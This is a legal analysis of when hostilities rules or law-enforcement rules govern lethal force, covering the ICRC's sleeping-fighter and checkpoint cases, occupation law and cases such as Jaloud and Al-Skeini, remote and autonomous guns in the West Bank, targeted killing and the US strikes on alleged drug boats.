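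Under the control test, the circumstances also matter. Gaggioli and Robert Kolb, a Geneva international lawyer, set three conditions for applying hostilities rules. The target must be legitimate under IHL, the state must have too little control to make an arrest, and the level of violence must be high. If any condition is missing, law-enforcement rules apply. All three are met when a fighter is in a mountain camp that the army would have to storm, but only the first is met when the same fighter is buying bread in a quiet town full of government police.

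The control test is based on the idea that each set of rules presupposes a certain kind of situation. Police can put arrest first because they usually have time, reinforcements and access to the place, which soldiers under fire usually lack. Under the test, human rights law therefore normally governs a government's use of force on territory it runs, except where that law becomes unworkable.

A related proposal would use location alone, applying hostilities rules inside the "conflict zone" and law-enforcement rules outside it. Its supporters cite a passage in the Tadić decision that limits some provisions of IHL to the area of fighting. But the judges were mainly trying to show that other provisions, on the treatment of prisoners and civilians, apply across the whole country. The location test can also produce the opposite result from the control test. Suppose an army has firmly controlled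 a street in a contested city for a week. The location test would apply hostilities rules because the street is in the conflict zone, while the control test would favor law-enforcement rules because an arrest there may be easy.

### The fighter asleep at home

The ICRC brought these proposals to its expert meeting in Geneva on 26 and 27 January 2012. The 22 participants spoke in a personal capacity and under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. They received a background paper with five cases and had to decide whether hostilities rules or law-enforcement rules applied to each. The cases concerned a sleeping fighter, a riot, a criminal group, escaping detainees and a checkpoint. All five involved a state using force against people, not objects, in an internal conflict. The meeting was a careful survey of professional opinion, but it was small,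 and the ICRC did not adopt the results as its own legal position.

In the sleeping-fighter case, a government is fighting an organised armed group. One of the group's fighters is asleep at home with his family, in territory the government controls. The army learns where he is and decides to launch an operation against him. The experts also had to consider whether it would matter if the fighting were confined to another part of the country, or if the army had firm control of the area and there was little violence.

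A narrow majority of the experts chose hostilities rules, under which the army may attack the man in his bed if it takes precautions and does not expect excessive harm to his family. They relied mainly on lex specialis, arguing that IHL's specific rules on who may be attacked in war prevail over the general rules of human rights law. They also argued that allowing the army to kill a fighter only when he poses an imminent threat in effect treats him as a civilian and erases IHL's central distinction between fighters and civilians. Some objected that this limit would be unequal, since a regular soldier in a war between states may be attacked in his sleep but an insurgent could not be.

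The minority chose law-enforcement rules, for several reasons. Some accepted lex specialis but denied that it always favours IHL. They would apply the rules with the "greatest common contact surface area" with the facts, and here only the man's membership of the group favoured hostilities rules. He was asleep at home, isolated, and could have been arrested. If he had been sleeping in an insurgent camp, these experts would have chosen hostilities rules. Others held that law-enforcement rules are the default in an internal conflict, but are flexible enough to take account of the war. Another suggestion was to apply whichever rules would lead to the fewest deaths.

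The minority's best argument is that IHL is a weak candidate for the more specific law in internal conflicts because it leaves its central term undefined. IHL defines combatants in detail for wars between states, but in internal conflicts it recognises no combatant status, no treaty defines a fighter, and fighters often wear no uniform. The majority could reply that armies do attack insurgents for being insurgents, and that this state practice has filled the gap. The ICRC's 2009 definition of a fighter, based on the person's continuous function in the group, also fills it, but some of the experts did not accept that definition.

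Nearly all the experts, on both sides, rejected the conflict zone as a legal criterion. They asked who would draw its boundary, whether a camp outside it would be immune, and whether a strike in a quiet area would turn that area into a conflict zone. They also criticised the control test as too dependent on context. The army may control the house but not the village, and other fighters may come to the man's aid during the arrest. One expert thought such factors were better suited to judges, who weigh them afterwards, than to soldiers, who have seconds to decide.

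Although that objection is strong for a soldier under fire, it is weak here because the officers have time to ask whether the police control the village. The army has located a sleeping man and is still planning the operation.

In practice the two sides were closer than their legal views suggest. Most of the experts who would allow the attack expected a reasonable commander to order a capture instead, because a prisoner can provide intelligence and a raid that kills a man beside his family can turn a town against the government. But they regarded this as policy, which a commander may change, so an attack would still be lawful. All the experts agreed that if the man is instead a civilian who took part in hostilities but has since stopped, the army may not attack him and must arrest him.

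### What human rights bodies have decided

Supporters of law-enforcement rules often cite *Guerrero v Colombia*, the Human Rights Committee's 1982 decision on a police ambush in Bogotá. The police had raided a house in April 1978 while searching for a kidnapped former ambassador. They did not find him, but they stayed and shot seven people arriving at the house. The police first claimed that the seven had died resisting arrest. Forensic examination showed that none had fired a weapon and that the police had shot some in the back or head at close range. They had shot María Fanny Suárez de Guerrero several times after she had died of a heart attack. The committee faulted the police for giving no warning and found that they had no need to defend anyone and were not preventing an escape.

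As in the sleeping-fighter case, the police carried out a planned operation at a house in a city under government control. But the case supports the control test less than this resemblance suggests. The police only suspected that the victims were guerrillas, and IHL treats people whose status is in doubt as civilians, so the killings would probably have been unlawful under hostilities rules too. The committee also did not discuss IHL, so it did not explain why law-enforcement rules should prevail over it.

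*Gül v Turkey* (2000) has a similar limitation. Turkish officers searching for members of the PKK fired through the door of a flat and killed the man behind it. The European Court called their response "grossly disproportionate". Turkey has never accepted that it was fighting an armed conflict against the PKK, which may explain why the Court did not apply IHL. Some of the ICRC's experts therefore thought the Court's Turkish cases were no guide to how the two laws interact. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, by contrast, usually relies on IHL. It treated the people who attacked the Argentine army base at La Tablada as legitimate targets because they were directly participating in hostilities.

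A government's denial that it is in an armed conflict with a non-state group can change the law that a court applies. Regan observes in *International Law and the Humanization of Warfare* that if the court accepts the denial, only human rights law is left to apply. Regan sees this as an opportunity for courts to protect life more strictly than IHL does. The drawback is that soldiers trained for battle may later have to justify each shot under rules they were never trained or equipped to follow.

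### Must soldiers capture when they can?

Lawyers who agree that hostilities rules apply still disagree about whether those rules ever require capture. In section IX of its 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, the ICRC restricted the killing of fighters based on the principles of military necessity and humanity. In its view, soldiers may use only as much force against a legitimate target as their military task requires. *When You Have to Shoot, Shoot*, an article on combatants' right to life, points out that even this controversial section was not meant for large battles between organised forces.

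The section drew sharp criticism. W. Hays Parks, a former legal adviser at the US Department of Defense, subtitled his response "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". Critics accept that necessity and humanity underlie IHL's rules but deny that they create a separate rule that a soldier could break while obeying all the others.

Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, defended a limited duty to capture in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013). He relied largely on the drafting history of two rules, the ban on inflicting unnecessary suffering and the protection of people hors de combat. In his account, the drafters of the 1977 Protocol understood that a defenceless enemy could be in his opponents' power without having surrendered. Goodman concluded that soldiers should not kill when killing is manifestly unnecessary, but he did not ask them to take extra risks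 to avoid it.

Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of armed conflict, replied the same year in *Wound, Capture, or Kill*. He denied that states had ever accepted a general duty to use the least harmful means against enemy fighters. In his view, the rule on unnecessary suffering limits how soldiers fight and does not protect a lawful target from being killed. But he accepted that a fighter who is completely at his enemy's mercy may already be hors de combat. The two therefore agree that a soldier standing over an unarmed man with handcuffs ready may not shoot, but they disagree about why. *Injecting Human Rights into International Humanitarian Law* goes further than either, using human rights principles to argue for a general least-harmful-means rule in hostilities.

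Schmitt's view of what states have agreed to is better supported, since few military manuals contain a duty to capture. Goodman's narrower claim is still plausible, because the treaty protects anyone in an enemy's power and does not make surrender the only way to come under that power.

Even with section IX, hostilities rules and law-enforcement rules would still have opposite starting points. Section IX lets soldiers kill the fighter unless capture is clearly possible without added risk, while law-enforcement rules require them to try to arrest him and let them kill him only if he threatens life and nothing less will work. Suppose the sleeping man keeps a rifle by his bed and the raiding party would probably lose a soldier trying to capture him. Section IX would allow the army to kill him. Law-enforcement rules would require it to find a safer way to arrest him, such as surrounding the house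 and calling on him to come out.

Autonomous weapons could weaken section IX further. A machine that cannot take prisoners can attack the man without endangering any soldier, while capturing him would mean sending soldiers in. If lawyers compare capture with a machine strike, capture almost always adds risk, so the duty to capture almost never arises. The ICRC's wording leaves open whether this is the right comparison.

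### Facts and legal judgments

Each approach combines things that someone can observe with things that someone has to decide.

| Approach | Facts to establish | Legal judgments to make | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, function or conduct | Who the person is, what they do for the group, what they are doing now | Whether there is an armed conflict, whether the group is a party to it, whether the person's role makes them a fighter | Allows killing where an arrest would be easy |
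| Control and violence | Where friendly and enemy forces are, whether troops can reach the person, how much fighting there has been | How much control is enough, over what area, and how much violence counts as high | No agreed thresholds |
| Conflict zone | Where fighting is taking place | Where the zone ends, and when a strike creates a new one | Fighters can shelter outside the zone |
| Fewest lives lost | How many people each course of action would probably kill | Whether the law contains any such preference | Would rarely allow hostilities rules to apply |
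| Section IX | Whether capture is possible and what it would risk | Whether the restriction is binding, and what counts as additional risk | Helps only after hostilities rules have been chosen |

The status test seems the more factual of the two main tests, but its facts matter only after someone has made several legal judgments. A camera can show that a man is carrying a rifle, but not that his group is organised enough to be a party to a conflict, or that fighting is his continuous function in the group. But officers and lawyers can settle much of this before an operation, and a man's role in an armed group does not usually change quickly.

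Control can change in minutes, when a patrol leaves or a second group of fighters arrives, so a commander who relies on the control test has to keep checking it until the moment of the shot. Gaggioli and Kolb's version also has a gap where control and violence are both low. Suppose a known fighter lives in a remote valley that the army cannot enter and where nobody has fought for a year. The army has too little control to arrest him, but there is also too little violence for hostilities rules to apply. Under law-enforcement rules, it may not kill him unless he poses an imminent threat. A supporter of the test could accept that result and tell the army to wait, but a commander who expects the man to lead an attack next month would find it much harder to accept.

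The choice of test matters less when soldiers can arrest a fighter without added danger. If they try to arrest him and shoot only if he threatens someone's life and nothing less will work, they comply with the rules on when to use lethal force under every approach in the table. If the arrest would be dangerous, the status test and the control test can lead to opposite results for the same man, and no court has settled which is right. A commander has to choose between the two tests before activating an autonomous weapon in such a place, because the weapon's sensors can supply some of the facts but cannot determine which facts are legally relevant.

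## Which rules govern force in occupied territory?

An army that occupies foreign territory is both a party to a war and the local police. It may still attack enemy fighters, but because it has displaced the local government, it must also keep order among civilians. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 requires an occupier to "restore, and ensure, as far as possible, public order and safety", and to respect the territory's existing laws unless absolutely prevented.

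The duty begins once the army is in charge. Under Article 42, an occupation covers only territory where the army has established its authority and can exercise it. In its 2005 judgment on the Congo, the ICJ held that stationing Ugandan troops at Kisangani airport did not by itself make the airport occupied territory. Uganda would have had to replace the Congolese government's authority with its own. A night raid into enemy territory therefore doesn't give the raiders a duty to police it.

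Neither the Hague Regulations nor the Fourth Geneva Convention specifies when soldiers keeping order may shoot. The ICRC put this problem to a group of experts in Geneva in October 2009. Some argued that occupied territory is by definition under control, so only law-enforcement rules can apply there. Articles 5 and 68 of the Convention give this some support, because they imply that an occupier will capture and try people who threaten its security. Other experts pointed to Article 53, which lets an occupier destroy property if military operations make it absolutely necessary, and so implies that fighting may continue. Most concluded that both sets of rules can apply in the same occupation at the same time, since one area may be calm while another is a battlefield.

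### The threat or the fighting

Watkin (2012), in *Use of force during occupation*, argued that the nature of the threat decides which rules apply. Watkin, formerly the senior lawyer of the Canadian Forces, drew mainly on Iraq in 2003 and 2004, where the occupiers faced insurgents, criminals and angry crowds. Soldiers may use hostilities rules against an organised resistance movement, another armed group involved in the conflict, or a civilian directly participating in hostilities. Against rioters or ordinary criminals, they must use law-enforcement rules. The same test applies whether they are on patrol, guarding a base or checking cars.

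A majority of the ICRC's experts took the opposing view, that law-enforcement rules are the default in occupied territory and give way only when the threat clearly comes from the occupied state's armed forces or groups affiliated with them. They reasoned that an occupier temporarily does the work of a government, and that effective control normally implies calm. One expert added that soldiers in occupied territory often cannot tell fighters from peaceful civilians, which is another reason to start with the stricter rules.

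Watkin also accepts law enforcement as the default. The two views differ most over how much fighting must take place before hostilities rules apply. If the occupied state's own forces take up arms again, the experts would allow hostilities rules at once, however small the clash. But many armed groups in occupied territory do not fight for the occupied state. For these, some experts would require a new non-international armed conflict, with an organised group and violence of a certain intensity. Until then, they said, attacking the group's members would mean attacking civilians, unless those members were directly participating in the original war.

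Suppose a city has been quiet for two years. One evening, a new group with a commander and a store of weapons fires on a patrol, and its members then go home. On Watkin's view, the army could probably treat them as fighters and attack them that night. On the stricter view, one evening's shooting is not enough to start a new conflict, so the army must try to arrest them.

Critics at the meeting called the stricter view unrealistic, because no occupier would wait for attacks to become intense enough. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because law-enforcement rules already let a patrol shoot back at people who are shooting at it. They do not let the army kill those people later while they sleep, which is still a serious restriction for a commander who expects another ambush in the morning. One expert suggested a compromise in which the group must be organised but the violence need not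 be so intense, since the occupation is already part of an armed conflict. Two others warned that a special threshold for occupations would make the law even harder to apply.

The experts also discussed whether the length of the occupation should matter. One thought that law-enforcement rules should gradually apply more as the years pass. Two replied that length is a poor guide, because hostilities have continued or resumed in recent long occupations.

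The experts were firmer that an occupier cannot make hostilities rules apply merely by using military equipment. Euro-Med Monitor, an advocacy group, reported that about three Israeli tanks took up positions near Jenin refugee camp in the West Bank in early 2025, the first since 2002. The group described the area as purely civilian, while Israel said it was fighting militants there. By the experts' reasoning, neither claim can be established from the presence of tanks. Hostilities rules would govern force against members of an armed group that was actually fighting, and law-enforcement rules would govern force against everyone else in the camp.

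### How control brings in human rights treaties

Watkin and several of the ICRC's experts would take the standards for policing from IHL itself, including Article 43. This avoids the dispute over whether human rights treaties apply abroad and makes it easier to prosecute an unlawful killing as a war crime. But human rights treaties can allow the dead person's family to complain to an international court or committee, and IHL usually does not. To complain, the family must show that the victim was within the state's "jurisdiction".

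Jurisdiction normally covers a state's own territory. The European Court of Human Rights set out the exceptions in *Al-Skeini v United Kingdom* (2011), which concerned six Iraqis who died in or around Basra in 2003, during the British occupation. A state has jurisdiction abroad if it has effective control of an area, or if its agents exercise authority and control over a person. The Court held that Britain had taken on powers that normally belong to a government, in particular responsibility for security. Iraqis who died during British security operations were therefore within Britain's jurisdiction, although the Court had earlier refused to extend jurisdiction to people bombed from the air in Belgrade.

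In its July 2024 advisory opinion on the Occupied Palestinian Territory, the ICJ confirmed that human rights treaties continue to apply in armed conflict and occupation, and held that Israel must observe the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and other human rights treaties in the territory. It found that Israel had used excessive force against Palestinians, contrary to its duties under both IHL and human rights law. It also found Israel's presence in the territory unlawful, but this did not relieve Israel of its duties towards the people living there.

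Israel withdrew its ground forces from Gaza in 2005, but according to the opinion it still had obligations under occupation law, in proportion to the control it kept, including over Gaza's borders and airspace. The judges did not address Israel's conduct in Gaza after the attacks of October 2023. The opinion is not binding and does not settle which rules govern a particular shot, but it makes it hard to argue that an army ends all its duties by withdrawing its soldiers and monitoring the territory from a distance.

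### Jaloud and the unmanned post

The case closest to an unmanned checkpoint is *Jaloud v Netherlands* (2014). Khairullin reproduces the Court's account of the facts in *ECHR, Jaloud v. The Netherlands*. At about 2.12 a.m. on 21 April 2004, someone in a car fired at the Iraqi guards of a checkpoint in south-eastern Iraq and drove away. Six Dutch soldiers arrived about twenty minutes later. About fifteen minutes after that, a Mercedes approached at speed, hit one of the barrels that marked the checkpoint and kept going. The Dutch lieutenant fired 28 rounds, and some of the Iraqis may have fired too. A passenger, Azhar Sabah Jaloud, died within the hour.

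The Netherlands argued that it was not an occupying power and that authority lay with others. The Court replied that whether the Netherlands was an occupying power was not decisive. The Netherlands had kept full command of its troops and assumed responsibility for security in the area. The Iraqis at the checkpoint were under the "command and direct supervision" of a Dutch officer. Jaloud was therefore within Dutch jurisdiction, which the Netherlands had exercised "for the purpose of asserting authority and control over persons passing through the checkpoint".

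Brehm infers that jurisdiction can exist without the direct involvement of a state's own agents, because Dutch soldiers did not man the checkpoint. This goes further than the facts allow, since a Dutch patrol was present alongside the regular Iraqi guards and its commander fired most or all of the shots. The Court has not decided whether jurisdiction would exist if none of the state's agents were at the checkpoint.

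The Court's emphasis on purpose would still help the family of someone killed at an unmanned post. Strasbourg Observers (2014), a blog on the Court's case law, reads the judgment as creating a new kind of jurisdiction over individuals. On this reading, Jaloud came under Dutch control by passing through a checkpoint set up to assert that control, not by being shot. A barrier with a camera and a gun has the same purpose as one with six soldiers. The state that installed the gun controls it at least as firmly as the lieutenant controlled the Iraqi guards, who could have disobeyed him.

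A government could answer that an autonomous gun is designed to fire without direct supervision, and cite Milanovic's reading of *Al-Skeini*, under which a state that uses armed drones abroad controls neither the area nor the person it kills. But a checkpoint, unlike a drone, physically stops people and makes them submit to inspection. Brehm adds that states must not be able to escape their treaty duties by adopting a weapon that reduces human control. That argument is a good reason for a court to find jurisdiction, but no court has yet had to accept it.

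In a settled occupation, the family may not need this argument, because the occupier already has effective control of the area. The argument would matter more where a state polices a road abroad without running the territory around it, as the Dutch claimed they were.

The Court found unanimously that the Netherlands had failed to investigate the death effectively (European Court of Human Rights, 2014). Among other failings, the authorities had withheld a list of which Iraqi guards had fired and how many rounds, had not kept the lieutenant from conferring with other witnesses before questioning him, and had lost metal fragments taken from the body. The Court did not rule on whether the lieutenant's shots were lawful, since the complaint was about the investigation. A gun could record each shot automatically, but that would help only if the army preserved the record and gave it to the investigators.

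### The car that fails to stop

The ICRC's 2012 case of the speeding car that ignores an order to stop is set in an internal conflict, but according to the foreword to Gaggioli's report, its lessons largely apply to international conflicts, which include occupations. An occupier's soldiers would therefore also have to base their response on what they know about the driver.

Soldiers at a checkpoint who know a driver is an ordinary civilian may use force to make him stop, but they may not kill him for disobedience alone. If they know he is a lawful target, they may attack him. Watkin points out that this knowledge can come from an informant, another checkpoint or an aircraft that has followed the car. The soldiers then do not have to wait until the driver is close enough to set off a bomb, though they must still consider the civilians around him.

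If they do not know who he is, they must escalate. The experts broadly agreed on this but gave different legal reasons.

Many derived escalation of force from IHL, which requires soldiers to presume that an unidentified person is a civilian and to do everything feasible to verify a target. A warning helps them find out who is coming, because they can see whether a driver brakes. Others derived it from law-enforcement rules. They argued that IHL treats the driver as a civilian as long as his status is in doubt, and that the rules on hostilities do not authorize force against civilians who are not participating. A third view placed escalation under self-defence, as many armies' rules of engagement do.

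Experts who found escalation of force in IHL thought either set of rules would lead to the same result. The others thought hostilities rules would forbid any shot at an unidentified driver, while law-enforcement rules would sometimes permit one. The second group explains the final shot better, because a duty to verify requires soldiers to learn more but doesn't authorise them to fire if they are still unsure when the warnings run out. The first group could reply that by then a driver who has ignored every warning may have given the soldiers reasonable grounds to think he is attacking.

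Watkin treats the driver's reaction as one piece of evidence among several. Soldiers may also consider intelligence, the checkpoint's location, what it protects and how often insurgents use car bombs. This is sensible, because a driver may also fail to heed a warning because he panics or does not see it. A few of the ICRC's experts also thought that the number of recent incidents could matter. One argument at the meeting was that soldiers may use lethal force sooner where attacks are frequent, because an attack is then more likely. At the Dutch checkpoint, the earlier shooting would have given the soldiers a reason to expect another attack, though it did not show that the people in the Mercedes were involved.

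Escalation also takes time, and the time available depends largely on how the army has laid out the checkpoint. A car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres every second. If the driver first sees a warning 150 metres away, the soldiers have six seconds to signal, judge his reaction, fire a warning shot and judge his reaction again. To have fifteen seconds, they would need to put the first sign 375 metres out or use obstacles that force cars to slow down. If the army leaves out the signs and obstacles, its soldiers are more likely to have to choose between shooting and being hit.

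The Dutch soldiers' instructions show how an army can turn this into orders. The soldiers had to warn before firing if circumstances permitted, fire only aimed shots, fire no more than necessary and stop as soon as they could. They could shoot at a person deliberately driving a car into them. But the instructions allowed potentially deadly force to prevent the theft of property essential to the mission. Law-enforcement rules would not permit that if the thief threatened nobody's life, so rules of engagement are not always narrower than the law.

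Watkin recommends one set of rules of engagement for occupied territory, instead of separate cards for policing and combat. Soldiers would start with law-enforcement rules and use escalation to find out whether the threat is more serious. For human soldiers, this is probably safer than having to choose a card as a car approaches a checkpoint. It still relies on someone there to recognise when the threat has changed.

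### Sentry guns in the West Bank and at the Gaza fence

Israel has installed guns in the West Bank that soldiers operate remotely. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) shows two of them beside cameras on a guard tower above Al-Aroub refugee camp. The army also put the technology in Hebron. The guns use artificial intelligence to track targets and can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. According to Ynetnews' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, the army said it was still testing the system and using only "non-lethal" rounds.

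The manufacturer, Smart Shooter, describes the product as "an automatic targeting and firing system for small arms" that fits any rifle, according to Proto Thema's *Israel pilots robotic machine gun at West Bank checkpoint* (2022). The company also says that more accurate fire protects both soldiers and civilians. The company has a commercial interest in these claims, and accuracy would not show that the soldier had a lawful reason to fire.

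Kamal Abu Hishesh, a camp resident who was then 19, told Euronews (2022) that the gun at Al-Aroub "fires by itself", but also that a soldier who sees a boy "presses a button or something" first. He said that it fired faster than soldiers do and that its tear gas could reach the far end of the camp. He could see where the gas landed but not what happened at the controls. His account fits a system in which software helps with the aiming and a soldier decides to fire, which would make it a remote-controlled weapon with automated tracking rather than an autonomous one.

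A second system, Roeh-Yoreh (Hebrew for "sees-fires"), is a lethal one. It is a tower made by the Israeli company Rafael, with surveillance equipment and a remote-controlled gun. According to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank*, the army introduced it in 2008 and had used it only along the Gaza fence, where it proved ineffective. The article relayed an Israeli Army Radio report that the army was preparing to put the system at checkpoints across the West Bank. Libertarian Institute's *Israel to Deploy Dozens of Autonomous Weapons Systems in West Bank* (December 2024) covered the same report and called the weapons autonomous, which conflicts with Middle East Eye's description of them as remote-controlled. The radio report described a plan, so it does not establish that the guns are now in use in the West Bank.

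Moving such a gun from the Gaza fence to a West Bank checkpoint could change the law that governs most of its shots. Armed groups have attacked across the fence, though it has also been the site of mass protests. Most people at a checkpoint are travelling to work, school or hospital, and law-enforcement rules apply to them by default. Those rules require graded force, which a tower with only a lethal gun cannot provide unless soldiers, barriers or other equipment supply the less forceful steps. The guns at Al-Aroub suit crowd control, but if armed fighters attacked the tower, the army could not lawfully use the tear gas to fight them, because riot-control agents are banned as a method of warfare.

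In both systems, a soldier watching a screen has to work out which kind of situation it shows. Mohammed, Tufaha and colleagues (2026) reported for the Associated Press that clashes broke out across the West Bank on 24 July 2026 after a killing, and that Israel deployed troops widely. On such a day, a checkpoint camera might show a gunman, a stone-thrower and a family trying to get home, all within a few minutes. The soldier could lawfully attack a gunman who was a fighter. Lesser force might be justified against the stone-thrower, and none against the family.

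## Which rules govern force against suspected terrorists?

IHL always applies in occupied territory, but it may not apply when a state uses force against suspected terrorists. Hostilities rules govern a killing only if there is an armed conflict and the force is part of it. Otherwise, both soldiers and police must follow law-enforcement rules. Calling the suspect a terrorist does not change this. Listing a group as a terrorist organisation may give a government powers under national law, such as freezing bank accounts, but it does not create a right under international law to attack the group's members on sight.

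### When terrorism becomes armed conflict

The standard test for an internal armed conflict comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes in the Prijedor district of Bosnia in 1992. His lawyers argued that there was no fighting there at the time, so the Yugoslavia tribunal could not try him for violating the laws of war. The judges disagreed and defined an internal armed conflict as protracted armed violence involving at least one organised armed group. Later judgments divided this definition into two requirements: the group must be organised and the violence must be intense.

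Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear*, a legal analysis of recent US strikes at sea, quotes the tribunal's indicators of organisation and intensity. In *Haradinaj*, the judges assessed organisation by looking for a command structure, disciplinary rules, a headquarters, control of territory, access to weapons and recruits, and the ability to plan military operations and negotiate a ceasefire. In *Boškoski*, they assessed intensity from the seriousness and spread of the attacks, the number of troops, the use of heavy weapons, the casualties, the number of civilians who fled, and whether the UN Security Council had taken an interest. A group need not meet every indicator, and the tribunal set no minimum number of deaths.

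| Group | Organisation | Intensity | Rules on force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people planning to bomb a railway station | No command structure, territory or military training | A single attack, however deadly, is normally not enough | Law-enforcement rules |
| An armed group that has held several towns for a year | Commanders, recruits, a headquarters | Regular battles, shelling, civilians in flight | Hostilities rules against its fighters, law-enforcement rules against ordinary civilians |
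| A gang that sells drugs and murders its rivals | Often a leader and weapons, but rarely the ability to fight as a military force | Many killings, but little sustained combat | Usually law-enforcement rules |

Different rules could apply to the five people in the first row if they took orders from the group in the second. They might then be fighters in an existing conflict, and their plan could be part of it. If they had only watched the group's videos and decided to imitate it, they would still be criminals under law-enforcement rules. The police may not know which is true until they have arrested someone.

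Terrorist attacks can also help create an armed conflict. The tribunal held in *Boškoski* that isolated acts of terrorism may not reach the intensity an armed conflict requires, but that a long series of them counts towards it, especially if the army has to fight the people responsible. The fighting can be brief, and the Inter-American Commission found an armed conflict in the 1989 attack on Argentina's La Tablada base, which lasted about thirty hours. A few scholars would drop the intensity requirement. Brehm cites Adil Haque, an American law professor, who argues that the first use of force by or against a sufficiently organised group should be enough. That would make the start of a conflict easier to identify, but it would let a government switch to hostilities rules after one shooting.

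### Criminals linked to an armed group

One of the five cases the ICRC put to its experts in 2012 concerned the fight against crime during an internal conflict. Fighters are usually also criminals under national law, so a state that uses force against them may be conducting hostilities and enforcing the law at once. Gaggioli adds that a foreign army invited by the government may also have both tasks, helping the local police keep order and attacking the armed group. The government's consent does not merge the two tasks.

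A smuggler who sells rifles to an insurgent group commits a crime that helps the group fight, but he isn't a fighter unless he joins it and fighting becomes his continuous function. The coalition in Afghanistan eventually took a similar view of the drug lords who financed the Taliban.

Transport is a harder case than finance. According to Just Security, the experts behind the ICRC's 2009 guidance distinguished between two trips by a civilian driving an ammunition truck. If he delivers ammunition to a firing position at the front, he is almost certainly participating directly in hostilities. If he takes it from a factory to a port, he is not, because too many steps separate the drive from any harm to the enemy. The truck is a lawful target on both trips, but on the second an attacker must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. The US Defense Department likewise concluded that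 the drivers who took the Islamic State's oil to market were civilians.

An organisation can also have both fighters and other members. In Just Security's example, Hamas governed Gaza, while its armed wing, the al-Qassam Brigades, conducted military operations. Israel could attack members of the Brigades because of their membership, but not everyone who worked for Hamas. Intelligence that a man "belongs to Hamas" therefore doesn't establish that he is a fighter.

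### Two answers to targeted killing

Between 2000 and 2005, Israel's planned strikes killed nearly 300 members of armed Palestinian groups and about 150 people nearby, according to the organisations that challenged the policy in Israel's Supreme Court. In its December 2006 judgment (HCJ 769/02), the Court set conditions for each strike instead of declaring all targeted killings lawful or all of them unlawful.

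The Court held that Israel was in an international armed conflict with these groups because the fighting crossed the state's borders. It classified the groups' members as civilians and declined to recognise a third category of "unlawful combatants". They could therefore lose their protection only while directly participating in hostilities, but the Court read this condition broadly. It covered people who planned attacks or sent others to carry them out. It also covered someone who had made a terrorist organisation his "home", even while he rested between attacks. Someone who took part once and then left the fight regained protection.

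Even then, the army had to meet four conditions. It needed well-founded, convincing information about the person's identity and activities. It could not attack if it could use less harmful means, such as arrest and trial. It had to keep the expected harm to bystanders proportionate to the military advantage. After a strike, it had to conduct a thorough and independent investigation of the circumstances and of whether it had identified the right person.

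The Court took the arrest condition from the principle of proportionality in Israeli law, so the judgment is weak evidence that IHL itself imposes this condition. Lawyers still dispute whether it does. The Court accepted that soldiers need not attempt an arrest that would put their own lives at too great a risk or endanger many civilians. It thought arrest would be most practical under occupation, where the army controls the area.

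The United States gave a different answer after the attacks of September 2001. It argued that it was in a non-international armed conflict with al-Qaeda and associated forces, and that the conflict was not confined to Afghanistan. On this view, a member of al-Qaeda who moved to Yemen or Somalia remained a lawful target. The United States accepted that it also had to respect the host country's sovereignty, but considered a strike permissible if that country consented or was "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat.

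Under the American view, a fighter cannot gain immunity by crossing a border to rest and returning the next week. But the view has no clear geographical limit. If a conflict extends wherever a fighter goes, hostilities rules could govern a strike on a man in a quiet suburb of a European country, and that country's objection would be the only obstacle. A government could also combine small clashes with different groups in different countries into a single conflict, even though no clash would be intense enough to count as one alone. The ICRC rejects the idea of a single worldwide conflict and would apply law-enforcement rules to a fighter who has moved to a country not involved in the fighting.

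Suppose a bomb-maker lives in a city abroad where the local police are willing to arrest him. The Israeli conditions would require an arrest, but the American legal theory would not. Under rules that President Obama adopted in 2013, US forces could strike outside areas of active hostilities only if capture was not feasible and they were nearly certain that no civilians would die, but a president can withdraw such rules without changing the law. If the bomb-maker lived in a mountain valley that no police force could reach, both approaches would probably allow a strike.

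The Israeli approach is the better of the two for counterterrorism, because it requires the army to consider in every case whether it could arrest the suspect instead, and to check after an attack whether it identified the target correctly. But it applies only in an armed conflict.

### The US strikes on alleged drug boats

Since September 2025, the US military has been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, counted at least 249 dead and 81 destroyed vessels by 1 December 2026. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reports at least 248 dead, even though its count includes two people killed on 5 December.

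The administration has offered two legal justifications for its strikes on drug boats. The first is self-defence. Just Security reported early in the campaign that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the president may "eliminate immediate threats to the United States". The second is armed conflict. *Why U.S. Strikes Against Drug Boats Matter* (Corn, 2025) reports that the administration told Congress it was in a non-international armed conflict with Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. In its notices, the administration also called the smugglers "unlawful combatants", the category that the Israeli court had declined to recognise.

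The US administration's claims of self-defence and armed conflict raise separate legal questions. Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter concerns whether a state may use force across borders, and it requires an armed attack. Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) accepts that a terrorist organisation can commit such an attack, as al-Qaeda did in 2001, but denies that supplying drugs to willing customers qualifies. Even a valid claim of self-defence would not make every person on a suspected drug boat a lawful target. The crew would be lawful targets only if there were an armed conflict and they were fighters or direct participants in it.

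Just Security applies the *Tadić* test and finds no armed conflict between the United States and the cartels. The cartels are not organised to fight as military forces, and only the United States has used military means. A few groups, such as the National Liberation Army (ELN) in Colombia, may be organised enough, but they fight their own governments and have not directed hostilities at the United States. The article adds that the crews would be civilians even if there were a conflict. If driving ammunition to a port is too remote from the fighting to count as direct participation, so is carrying drugs to a future buyer.

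The intensity test measures fighting between the parties, so overdose deaths do not count towards it. This answers what would be the administration's best argument, that drugs kill far more Americans than most armed groups could. A state could create a conflict by shooting first and often if its own strikes were enough to meet the test, although the administration could argue that more than eighty strikes in fifteen months is a considerable amount of violence. Brehm notes that human rights law does not leave a government free to escalate its own force to bring about an armed conflict. The strikes also do not show that the cartels were organised as armed groups. Most legal commentators have rejected the administration's claims, and on the public evidence they are right.

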